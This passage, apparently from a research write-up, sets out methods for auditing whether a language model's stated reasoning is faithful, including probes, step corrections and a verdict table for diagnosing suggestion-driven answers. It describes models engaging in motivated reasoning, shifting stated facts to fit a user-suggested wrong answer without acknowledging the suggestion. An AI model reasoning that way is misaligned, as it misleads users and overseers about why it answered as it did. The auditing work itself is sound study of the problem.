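It is still unclear whether the model had settled on B at the start, and a probe that predicts the coming answer could help. Suppose the probe predicts B when the user suggests B and C when the user suggests C. We would expect this if the model had already chosen its answer, but the probe may only be detecting the option named in the prompt.

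A model may also change an early answer. Cox and colleagues' early probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, yet every model changed its answer more than half the time when the researchers replaced its reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer. The probe result is therefore consistent with both explanations. The six corrected runs that ended in A show that B was not guaranteed from that point on, but they don't show when the model first favoured B.

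### From results to a verdict

The mineral answer is a case of motivated reasoning. We don't know when the model settled on B, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on that. The proof is a case of competent planning, because its steps are valid when read in order and the model usually stops trying to prove a theorem that is false. An auditor could use the following table for other cases.

| Effect of the suggestion | Stated facts and steps | After a key step is corrected | Verdict |
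|---|---|---|---|
| The answer follows it, even to wrong options | They change to suit each option, and the text doesn't mention the suggestion | The answer usually stays, with new errors | Motivated reasoning |
| The answer follows it | They stay true, and the text credits the user | The answer may stay, with the user's view as the stated reason | Open deference, which may or may not be wise |
| The answer changes only when the suggestion is right | They hold when checked | The answer follows the working | A suggestion that the model checked |
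| None, or the endpoint is the task itself | They hold when read forwards, and the model abandons a false endpoint | The model keeps the true step | Competent planning or an honest derivation |
| None | The same error appears whatever the user suggests | The answer follows the correction | An ordinary mistake |
| The hinted answer becomes more common, but the working often overturns it | Some facts or arguments shift, while others stay the same | The answers split | Mixed |
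| Too small to measure with the samples available | Any errors could be slips | The auditor can't run the test, or the model can solve the problem without its working | Undetermined |

If 12 of the 20 corrected runs had ended in A, "mixed" would have been a better verdict for the minerals. The suggestion would still have biased the reasoning, but the working would have determined many of the answers. This is the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues describe.

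The mineral diagnosis took 140 queries, not counting the resampling of one line. An auditor who can only query the model can sample answers, move the suggestion, replace a theorem and ask for facts separately. Checking the stated facts also requires the full reasoning, because a summary might leave out the 248. Correcting a step requires a service that lets users supply the beginning of the model's reasoning.

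Probes, patching and steering require access to the model's internals. An auditor without that access can't repeat Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's comparison of text edits with patches, and won't be able to settle some cases. For example, an auditor couldn't tell by querying Haiku whether it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method.
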